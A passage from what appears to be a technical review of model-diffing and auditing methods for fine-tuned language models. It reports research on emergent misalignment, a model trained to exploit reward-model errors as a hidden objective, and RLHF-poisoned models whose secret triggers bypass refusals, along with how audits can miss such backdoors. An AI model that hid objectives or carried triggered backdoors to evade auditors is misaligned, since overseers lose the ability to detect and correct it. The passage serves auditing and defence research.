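Latents exclusive to one model don't always fire often, either. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, with an ordinary dense one. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared ones, but those exclusive to the dense model fired relatively rarely.

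### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) enforces exclusivity directly with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for A has no decoder direction in B, so reducing B's reconstruction error can't turn it into a shared latent.

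The test used artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, of which about 51 were exclusive to each model. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in their own training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the dedicated version. It also generally produced more false positives, in which a reserved latent represented a shared concept or no concept.

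The same trade-off appears in real models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two models from different developers, the dedicated crosscoder found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Subtracting the Qwen latent made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre more truthfully. An ordinary crosscoder explained the same share of the variance, 81.7%, but had only broader political latents. These ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd for exclusivity, so an auditor reading the top thousand would have missed both.

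The drawback is a long list of candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model, or about 6,550 latents, without knowing how many concepts were exclusive to each one. About 9,300 of the reserved latents were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 602 as potentially important, but most of these concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking or sexual content, often with near-duplicates in both models' sections. The researchers highlight five latents with clear meanings and steering effects.

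They consider the tradeoff worthwhile because a missed behaviour is more dangerous than a false alarm, which an auditor can rule out by steering. That depends on being able to check the candidates, but there were thousands, so they relied on Claude to choose those related to harm or other concerning behaviour. Such a filter could easily discard a latent for false cake facts or a preference for Italian food, even if the crosscoder had found it.

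Results also vary between runs. The latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in all five dedicated crosscoders, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared less often.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the method as a screening tool and suggests that it would be particularly useful for monitoring updates, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. But the method has the least support for comparing a model with its own updated version. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same mirrored pairs of latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found.

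## Late behaviour that reuses directions from pretraining

A behaviour learned late may not need its own direction if fine-tuning only changes when an existing feature is active or how the rest of the network uses it. The claim about learning order depends on the assumption that such a behaviour does need one.

The best-studied candidate is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers about one subject makes a model behave badly on many others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law or mathematics had similar effects, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward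 carries much less information than a written example, so the OpenAI researchers suspect that training uses something the model can already represent.

### A persona in the base model's dictionary

To look for it, they trained an SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining documents. It had 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. They then applied the SAE to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning, and measured how much each latent's average activation over 44 test prompts increased. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and steered with the top 1,000 to see which ones affected behaviour.

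The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth. In pretraining text, it fires most on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, especially instructions to play a character without limits. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong latents represent sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

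In the main comparison, the increase in this latent's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The test isn't fully independent, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. The latent was also not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, although some of those models gave slightly misaligned and often incoherent answers. But when only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation had already risen substantially while the misalignment score was still zero.

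Another experiment suggests why training would use this direction. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, without changing its weights, lowered its loss on all the bad-advice datasets. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss immediately by strengthening the persona, much as the linear networks learned a new output faster when they could reuse a hidden direction.

This result fits poorly with the low-variance hypothesis, because the researchers found the source of a late behaviour with a dictionary trained on a model that had not been fine-tuned at all. It helped that they ranked latents by average increase, which can detect a constant shift, and that they used test prompts known to bring out the bad behaviour. An auditor wouldn't have such prompts, so the researchers repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and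 the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor could read that far down the list, but two of the ten strongest latents fell outside the top 1,000.

However, a dictionary from the base model describes every change in terms of old latents, so a new direction would appear as small increases in the old latents closest to it. The steering experiments show that the old direction is enough to cause misalignment, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning also added something else. Wang and colleagues also regard their case as a fairly easy audit, since the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and they already knew what behaviour to look for.

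### How old the persona is, and how widely shared

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether misalignment depends on a structure that exists before the bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of this difference for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

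Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had no bad training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Two further results complicate this. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked the ability to represent any bad speaker. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment, so either the finished model also expresses misalignment in other ways or removal at that point is a weaker intervention.

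Nadaf also tried stopping the weights from learning to write along the persona directions. Misalignment stayed about the same, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% in the unrestricted run. In three published misaligned models, only 0.3% of the weight difference lay along these directions, and subtracting that component didn't reduce misalignment. So a behaviour can depend on a direction in the activations even though the weight difference barely points along it. This may be because fine-tuning can change what triggers an old feature without changing how the model writes that feature.

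Nadaf's starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that the persona came from pretraining. The GPT-4o dictionary is better evidence for that, and so is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these latents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

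Researchers disagree about whether all misaligned models use the same direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice have very similar misalignment directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed this for datasets of advice or ordinary chat, but not for code.

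| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd tastes written as code | −0.12 |

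In Olmo, removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. An auditor can't count on a misalignment direction extracted from one model to detect or repair misalignment in another.

Vectors with low cosine similarity can still share a component. If two unit vectors each have a component of 0.4 along a common persona direction and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine similarity is only 0.16, but a latent that points along the common direction would respond to both. This may partly explain why one latent could flag both the code-trained and the advice-trained versions of GPT-4o, although it doesn't explain why the wrong direction made Olmo worse.

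Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that the model simply switches to an evil character. They measured the distance between each test prompt and the training data in the base model's activations. The fine-tuned models behaved worse on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 settings. When a system prompt told models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but the four individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. For Olmo, the evil prompt gave about the same correlation as fine-tuning. The distance result suggests that the persona is stronger on some prompts than others. If so, it would have variance across a varied set of prompts.

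Misaligned versions of a model may share parts of the network as well as directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment in each version, three were the same in all of them. The same head may function differently in each version, so this is weaker evidence than a successful steering experiment.

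### Old features in new contexts

Misalignment could be a special case, since fiction and online arguments give a model many chances to learn to represent unpleasant people. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose more broadly that ordinary chat-tuning mostly changes the conditions under which existing features fire and adds few new features.

They trained SAEs on general text using six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied the SAEs to the chat versions. Switching from general text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

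One explanation would be that the two models' activations are nearly identical. To test this, the researchers selected the tokens on which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction was still closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was, but only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

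The researchers take this as confirmation that features drift to new contexts. A control would make this more convincing, because they chose tokens on which the activations differed, and any sizable change might switch many latents on or off. Latents can also change without affecting behaviour.

In their study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers selected the 64 latents whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined them to approximate the model's refusal direction. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, while 64 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would reach only about 0.17. When the researchers instead chose latents by their response in the base model, the similarity was 0.34, and only five of the 64 latents were the same.

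Removing the approximate direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, the same effect as removing the true refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the version based on the base model's responses almost never caused a refusal. So old latents that respond to harmful requests only after chat-tuning help control refusal.

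But a cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for, and some of that could be new. The reconstruction scores don't rule out a few new features either, because on the tokens where the models differed most, the SAE's squared error was still 30–70% of the squared distance between them. Crosscoders also found some apparently chat-specific latents in the same model. The evidence supports the claim that reuse is a large part of what chat-tuning does, but not the stronger claim that chat-tuning creates nothing new.

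### A hidden objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used an auditing game to test whether investigators could uncover a model's trained-in goal without being told what it was. They first taught the model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that this training had not rewarded. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified its hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, analysis of the training data and attempts to provoke the behaviour.

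This shows that an SAE can help find a goal that nobody has named in advance, but it is less clear evidence of reuse. The first stage of training taught the model about the errors, so a dictionary trained after that stage could contain latents for the new knowledge. Showing that the objective used concepts from pretraining would require latents from a dictionary trained on the model before either stage, as in OpenAI's study. The teams also had several methods available, so their success can't be credited to SAEs alone.

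### A new reading of the same text

Fine-tuning can also leave a feature in place and change how the network uses it. The early feature from the first worked example adds length 4 to the activation on half of inputs. Suppose a later layer multiplies it by 0.5 to compute some output, and fine-tuning changes that multiplier to −0.5. The feature's contribution to the output then changes from 2 to −2. Below that layer, the activation difference between the two models is zero on every input, so no dictionary could find anything in it. Just above the layer, the models differ by 4 on half of inputs, so the difference has a variance of 4.

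In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for changes of this kind in six base models and their post-trained versions. The tasks included judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock compared the models' answers with linear probes trained on their activations, scoring both by d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if the ranking is reversed.

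For negated statements, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. But the answers from the base version of Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had a d′ of −0.88, which supervised fine-tuning raised to the maximum of 4.54. In OLMo 2, the d′ of the answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The base models already had the information but weren't using it properly in their answers. On authorship, post-training made the answers worse, by 0.34 on average.

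Two kinds of experiment show where such changes occur. Model stitching combines the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of another. Activation patching runs one model but replaces its activations, at a chosen layer and set of tokens, with those of the other model. The table gives results for Apertus on summaries of textbook chapters. The base model could classify these summaries by author slightly better than chance.

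| Version of Apertus | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| Model after SFT | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from the base model, other 24 from the SFT model | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers from the SFT model, other 24 from the base model | −0.50 |
| Base model, with SFT activations on the summary at layer 16 | 0.43 |
| Base model, with SFT activations after the summary at layer 16 | −0.42 |
| SFT model, with base activations on the summary at layer 16 | −0.11 |
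| SFT model, with base activations after the summary at layer 16 | 0.41 |

In the stitching results, eight early layers were enough to restore or destroy the judgment, so a change in reading need not lie in the last layers. For negated statements, the important weights were mostly in layers 9 to 16.

The patching results show that by layer 16 the difference was at the tokens after the summary, which hold the question and the cue for the answer. Swapping the activations on the summary itself had almost no effect. A change to the early layers can still alter how the model handles the question, because every layer processes every token. A probe trained on one version worked almost as well on the other at the tokens of the text, but lost accuracy at the last token, where the model forms its answer. An auditor who compared the models only on the text would therefore miss most of what affected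 the judgment.

However, fine-tuning sometimes changed the representation of the text. In Apertus, the summary's activations carried part of the difference up to layer 12. In OLMo 2, swapping in the fine-tuned activations on a negated statement at layer 12 gave the base model 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding correctly. The locations are approximate because hybrids can behave unlike either of the models they combine, as the score of −0.50 shows.

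Laubrock then deliberately taught OLMo 2's base model to judge authorship by fine-tuning it on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 labelled news articles. Its d′ on new articles was 4.28 after training with correct labels and 0.13 with random labels. Probe results on the text hardly changed. On short chat messages, the model did worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58. A probe trained to detect AI-written news in the base model made the same kind of mistake on these messages, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers. Fine-tuning seems to have connected the answer to a signal already in the base model, and the answer still depended on that signal where it was misleading.

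### Whether late layers need the early ones

A comparison at a middle layer can miss a behaviour even if the activations there do differ, because the difference may not be what causes the behaviour. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this by splitting each network at about 60% of its depth. Let U be the source of the activations entering the late layers and L the source of the late layers themselves. Each can be the base model B or the fine-tuned model D, which gives four combinations. For each one, Zhou calculated

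Y(U, L) = the logit of D's preferred next token − the logit of B's preferred next token,

at the first token on which the two models disagree. Replacing the late layers changes this margin by Y(B, D) − Y(B, B) if the earlier layers come from the base model, and by Y(D, D) − Y(D, B) if they come from the fine-tuned model.

| Fine-tuned model | Effect of its late layers on base activations | Effect on its own activations |
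|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, on average | 0.76 | 2.44 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics. Its late layers worked as well on the base model's activations as on its own. Their effect, a margin of 3.43, multiplies the odds of one token over the other by about 31 and required no change in the first 19 layers. Comparing activations at that depth would therefore miss it, even though those layers had changed too. In the instruction-tuned models, by contrast, the late layers had only about a third of their normal effect on base activations, so much of the change depended on earlier layers that an auditor could inspect.

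These models differ in many aspects of their training, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou trained two versions of each model to give the same answers in the same four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version received the request in plain English and the other as a made-up code. Both versions complied at least 99.8% of the time, but the late layers depended more on the same model's earlier layers after training with the codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already activates something useful in the base model, while the early layers have to learn what a new code means.

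These results cover only single tokens where the models disagree, in hybrids that nobody would deploy. They still show that two models can start from the same base and learn the same outputs, yet differ in where the change is visible.

### Three routes to a new behaviour

Fine-tuning can therefore add a new direction, make the model use an old direction more often or in new contexts, or change how the model reads an old direction. The low-variance hypothesis was framed with new directions in mind, but each of these changes poses a different problem for an auditor.

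| Route | Tools that can show it | Tools likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| New direction | SAE on the activation difference; crosscoder, if the feature is frequent or large enough | SAE trained on the base model |
| Old direction, used more | Change in how often or how strongly the base model's latents fire; average activation difference | Search for latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model |
| Old direction, read differently | Comparison of later layers or outputs; stitching and patching; possibly weight differences | Any comparison of activations before the changed computation |

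When fine-tuning makes a model use a direction from pretraining more often, the variance along that direction can rise. Suppose a persona adds length 2 to the activation and fires on 1% of chat responses before fine-tuning and 20% afterwards. The variance it contributes rises from about 0.04 to 0.64. A tool that looks only for new latents would miss this change, because the direction existed before fine-tuning.

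When fine-tuning changes how later layers use a direction from pretraining, the change is harder to find from activations alone, since the direction can keep exactly the same variance. Searching harder at the same layer doesn't help, so the auditor has to compare the models at several depths, both at the tokens where a model processes the user's text and at those where it forms its answer. Comparing outputs, as *Diff Mining* does, avoids having to choose a layer but still requires text that triggers the behaviour.

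Real behaviours can combine the routes. Refusal in Gemma appears to use old latents in new contexts, along with some that look specific to the chat model. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning changed how the model encoded negated statements, but when the task was to judge authorship, it mostly changed how the model handled the question. An auditor can't assume that every new behaviour will be visible in the same place, even within one model and one stage of training.

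## Reinforcement learning and the geometry of weight changes

An auditor who compares weights instead of activations doesn't have to choose texts or tokens. The auditor can also use the weight difference ΔW to test a version of the hypothesis about weights, in which pretraining has already used the strong directions of each weight matrix, so later training has to use the weak ones. The best evidence for this version comes from reinforcement learning.

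### Splitting a matrix into directions

The singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix W as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the singular values σ are positive and run from largest to smallest. The v's are perpendicular unit directions in the layer's input, and the u's are perpendicular unit directions in its output. The layer measures how much of the input lies along v₁, multiplies that by σ₁ and writes the result along u₁, then does the same for every other term. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of W, so each term has a definite share of the matrix's energy. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest approximation to W that uses k directions.

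Researchers apply this decomposition to W to find the directions that the base model's layer amplifies most, and to ΔW to find the directions that fine-tuning changed most. A direction can rank first in one and be negligible in the other.

### How many weights change

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares released models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It counts a weight as unchanged if its stored value is identical in both versions.

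| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| The resulting model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 0.6% |
| The resulting model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 68.3% |

Across all the models examined, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6–18.8%. The two 14B models are the most useful comparison because both started from the same base model and reached similar accuracy in mathematics. Training came equally late in both, so the difference comes from the method or its settings, and late training alone does not limit changes to a few weights.

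Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a format with only 8 significant binary digits. A weight of 0.05 has to move by about 0.00012 before its stored value changes, and a weight of 0.005 by about 0.000015. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, so the larger weight needs about 120 steps in the same direction and the smaller one about 15.

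When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) likewise reports that the gradients are dense and that sparsity depends mainly on the learning rate.

The same effect occurs without reinforcement learning. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) ran SFT and DPO on a small Qwen model without keeping a higher-precision copy of the weights, and rounding left 36–99% of them unchanged. Shiromani also repeated OLMo 2's DPO stage in higher precision and rounded only the finished model. About 48% of the weights matched the starting model exactly, the same share as in the released version. The number of unchanged weights therefore depends on the step size and the storage format as well as on what the model learned.

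### Which weights change

Zhu and colleagues agree that sparsity is a surface effect. Their main claim is that reinforcement learning tends to change certain weights, and that the pretrained model determines which ones. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, both runs in a pair changed 55–60% of the weights that either one changed, compared with 37–47% if the weights had been chosen at random. The changed weights formed stripes along rows or columns.

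To see whether these weights belong to the principal directions, the researchers approximated each matrix by its first k terms and called the largest entries of the approximation its principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of the principal weights, and more of the weights closest to zero, than chance would predict. It also rotated the principal directions only a little and left the singular values almost the same, while SFT rotated the directions much further.

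Zhu and colleagues found similar results for preference training. Two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, showed nearly unchanged singular values, small rotations and few changes to principal weights. This is their closest evidence on RLHF, but standard DPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas in RLHF the model writes new answers throughout training.

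Each of the two main measurements has a simpler partial explanation. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that weight changes from SFT and distillation were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning. A smaller change generally rotates a matrix less, whatever its direction, so a fair comparison would first scale the two changes to the same size. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides small changes to large weights. Zhu and colleagues found even less overlap after excluding principal weights of small magnitude, which rounding would also produce.

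A training experiment avoids the rounding problem. The researchers trained the 1.5B model with half of its weights frozen and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks. After 320 steps, it scored 53.8 when only the principal half could change, 55.4 when only the other half could, and 57.4 when every weight could. After 500 steps, the gap between the halves was still about 1.5 points. Non-principal weights therefore seem slightly more useful to reinforcement learning.

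### Scrambling a layer

As a causal test, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two attention layers of Qwen3 4B without changing what the layers compute. In one layer, they rotated the coordinates that connect two of its matrices, so that the rotations cancelled. In the other, they also reordered the attention heads. They then ran reinforcement learning on both the altered model and the original. The overlap between the weights that changed in each run fell to chance in the rewritten layers but stayed high in the untouched ones.

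The researchers conclude that the pattern comes from the pretrained geometry. The test rules out the possibility that changes occur at certain positions in a matrix regardless of the weights around them. But the rotation preserves every singular value and turns the singular vectors along with everything else in those coordinates. An update that turned with the layer would also land on different positions, whether or not it avoided the principal directions. The result therefore shows that the location of the changes depends on how pretraining arranged the layer, but not which aspect of that arrangement matters.

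### The three gates and their proofs

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with three "gates". The first is a limit on how far each step can change the model's output probabilities. For a small change Δ to the weights, the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in the weights. This sensitivity is also called curvature. If a step's divergence is at most K, and the curvature is at least μ in every direction the step might use, then the step's length is at most about √(2K/μ). Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised update obeys such a limit. They also show that clipping, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use, has a similar effect without an explicit divergence penalty. The proof covers a single small step, so it doesn't limit the total change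 over thousands of steps.

The second gate is the pretrained model's geometry. Let γ be the gap between the kth singular value of the weight matrix W and the next one, and let ‖ΔW‖ be the largest singular value of the change ΔW. By a standard theorem, the first k singular directions rotate by an angle whose sine is at most ‖ΔW‖/γ. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.01 and γ is 0.5, they can rotate by at most about 1.1 degrees, and no singular value can move by more than 0.01.

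These bounds apply to any change of that size, including random noise. They guarantee that a small change can't disturb the strong structure of W, but not that the change avoids that structure. Zhu and colleagues support that further claim by arguing that a limit on divergence favours directions of low curvature. They used principal weights as a stand-in for high curvature because they considered curvature too computationally demanding to measure directly.

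A stable set of singular values is also weak evidence that a model has hardly changed. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) added random noise to the base version of Qwen3 0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training change. The effective rank of the weights, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread, changed by about 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

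Rounding is the third gate, and the learning-rate experiment directly supports it. The first gate has a proof for a single step, but the key part of the second is still an interpretation.

### A dispute about curvature

Shiromani measured the curvature that Zhu and colleagues had approximated. For each weight change, he divided the curvature along it by the average curvature along random changes of the same size. A ratio of 1 means the change affects the output no more than a random one would.

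| Training stage | Size relative to all weights | Effect relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining, Olmo 3 7B | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT, Olmo 3 7B | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model, Olmo 3 7B | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO, OLMo 2 1B | 0.085% | 1,452 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO, OLMo 2 1B | 0.053% | 563 |

The ratios for reinforcement learning are in the hundreds, but they should be below 1 if it moved the weights in directions of unusually low curvature. Part of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning comes from size, because reinforcement learning changes the weights very little and the ratio falls as SFT moves the weights further. At equal size, though, the released reinforcement learning changes had 1.2 to 4.5 times the effect of Shiromani's own SFT run on a 7B model.

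Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, reach a compatible result for individual weights. They prove that the expected gradient for weight i is at most √Fᵢ times a constant that depends on the training method, where Fᵢ is the output's sensitivity to that weight. In Qwen3 1.7B, the most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights gave 85% of full training's improvement in mathematics, and training 5% gave 99%.

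These findings are evidence against low curvature as the explanation for the map of changed positions. They don't refute the map itself, because Adam rescales the gradients and rounding hides some of the resulting updates, so the weights with the largest gradients need not be those whose stored values change most often.

### What a weight change does to activations

An off-principal weight change isn't necessarily a low-variance change in activations, because, as the first section noted, activations also depend on the inputs. If the layer's inputs have covariance matrix C, a change ΔW alters its output by ΔWx for each input x. The variance of this activation difference, summed over all output directions, is

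tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The base matrix W doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose W multiplies one input coordinate by 4 and another by 1, and fine-tuning raises the second multiplier to 1.5. The change is entirely off-principal, because the strong direction keeps its singular value of 4 and the singular directions don't rotate. How much the change affects activations depends on the inputs.

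| Input variance, strong and weak direction | Output variance before | Output variance after | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 16 + 100 | 16 + 225 | 25 |
| 100 and 1 | 1,600 + 1 | 1,600 + 2.25 | 0.25 |

The total output variance more than doubles with the first set of inputs and rises by less than 0.1% with the second. With the first set, adding 0.5 to the strong multiplier instead would have produced an output difference with a variance of 0.25, a hundredth of the variance from the off-principal change.

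The output variance in the first row rises by 125 rather than 25 because the change adds to the layer's existing output. In general, the rise is tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) plus 2 tr(W C ΔWᵀ), and the second term can be negative. Because variance ignores constant shifts, the formula omits the change in the average output, which is ΔWμ, where μ is the average input.

The size of a weight change is a rough guide to how much it affects the activations. If ΔW draws on the inputs in the same proportions as W, the variance of the output difference, as a fraction of the layer's output variance, is the square of the change's relative size. A change of 0.1%, typical of reinforcement learning, would then produce a difference with about a millionth of the output variance, while an SFT change of 15% would produce one with about 2%. The small size of the weight change is therefore some reason to expect reinforcement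 learning to be inconspicuous in a model's activations as a whole, though a change that acts on a high-variance input direction would stand out more.

Later layers complicate this estimate. If the same text gives a layer the input x in the base model and x′ in the fine-tuned one, its outputs differ by

ΔWx′ + W(x′ − x).

The second term passes changes from earlier layers through the base matrix, which amplifies the parts that lie along its principal directions. An off-principal change in one layer can therefore reach later layers along their principal directions. Measuring C at every layer would show how common this is, but Zhu and colleagues analysed only the weights.

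### Finding a backdoor in the weight difference

A change that is tiny next to W can still be obvious in ΔW, which leaves out the original weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this to monitor fine-tuned models with a method called WeightWatch. In each layer, two matrices write directly into the model's activations. For each matrix, the method takes the 20 strongest output directions of ΔW and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations on ordinary traffic. It flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range, and widens the range to include the new value.

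If the method monitors t directions and has processed about n ordinary inputs, the chance of a false alarm on the next ordinary input is at most roughly 2t/n. In a model with 32 layers, it monitors 1,280 directions, so this bound is about 0.26% after a million inputs.

The clearest comparison with activation methods uses a model that other researchers had poisoned during RLHF so that it refuses harmful requests unless they contain a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan collected its activations just before it responded to 313 harmful requests and 313 similar but harmless ones. When they added triggered versions of all 313 harmful requests, the top two principal components separated the triggered requests from the rest, but PCA failed to separate them when they added only 10.

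The factor p(1−p) from the first section explains most of this. The share of inputs with the trigger falls from a third to 1.6%, which cuts the variance along the trigger's direction about fourteenfold. But one direction cleanly separated the triggered requests, and it was taken from ΔW and so required no triggered examples to find.

That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a method that kept only the strongest would have missed it. The researchers also chose it for the illustration while looking at the triggered requests. The full detector doesn't have this advantage, because it monitors all the directions at once. The next table compares the detector with a simple measure of how far each activation moved between the base and fine-tuned models. Both were tested on five models poisoned during RLHF, at a false alarm rate of about 2%.

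| Poisoned model | Triggers caught by WeightWatch | Triggers caught by length of activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

The baseline uses only the length of the difference, not its direction, so the comparison doesn't show that every activation-based method would do worse. On backdoors installed by other kinds of fine-tuning, WeightWatch usually caught at least 93% of triggered conversations. The main exception was a model with several triggers, where it caught 67%. The researchers suspect that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. WeightWatch did much better with other trigger words.

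### Auditing released models

Unlike monitoring, an audit before release can't wait until someone uses a trigger. To audit instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through them and had a language model summarise the most extreme conversations for each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. A follow-up test confirmed that Qwen used emoji more often, in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

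However, the number of directions is a poor measure of what a model was taught. About 5–8% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning data involved mathematics, but only 15 of its directions (1.5%) did. Political content made up roughly 2–4% of the data, but none of the directions involved it. The researchers suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

The directions come from the weights, but an auditor also needs conversations to find out what they mean. A backdoor therefore goes unnoticed if none of those conversations contains its trigger.

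### One strong direction and a long tail

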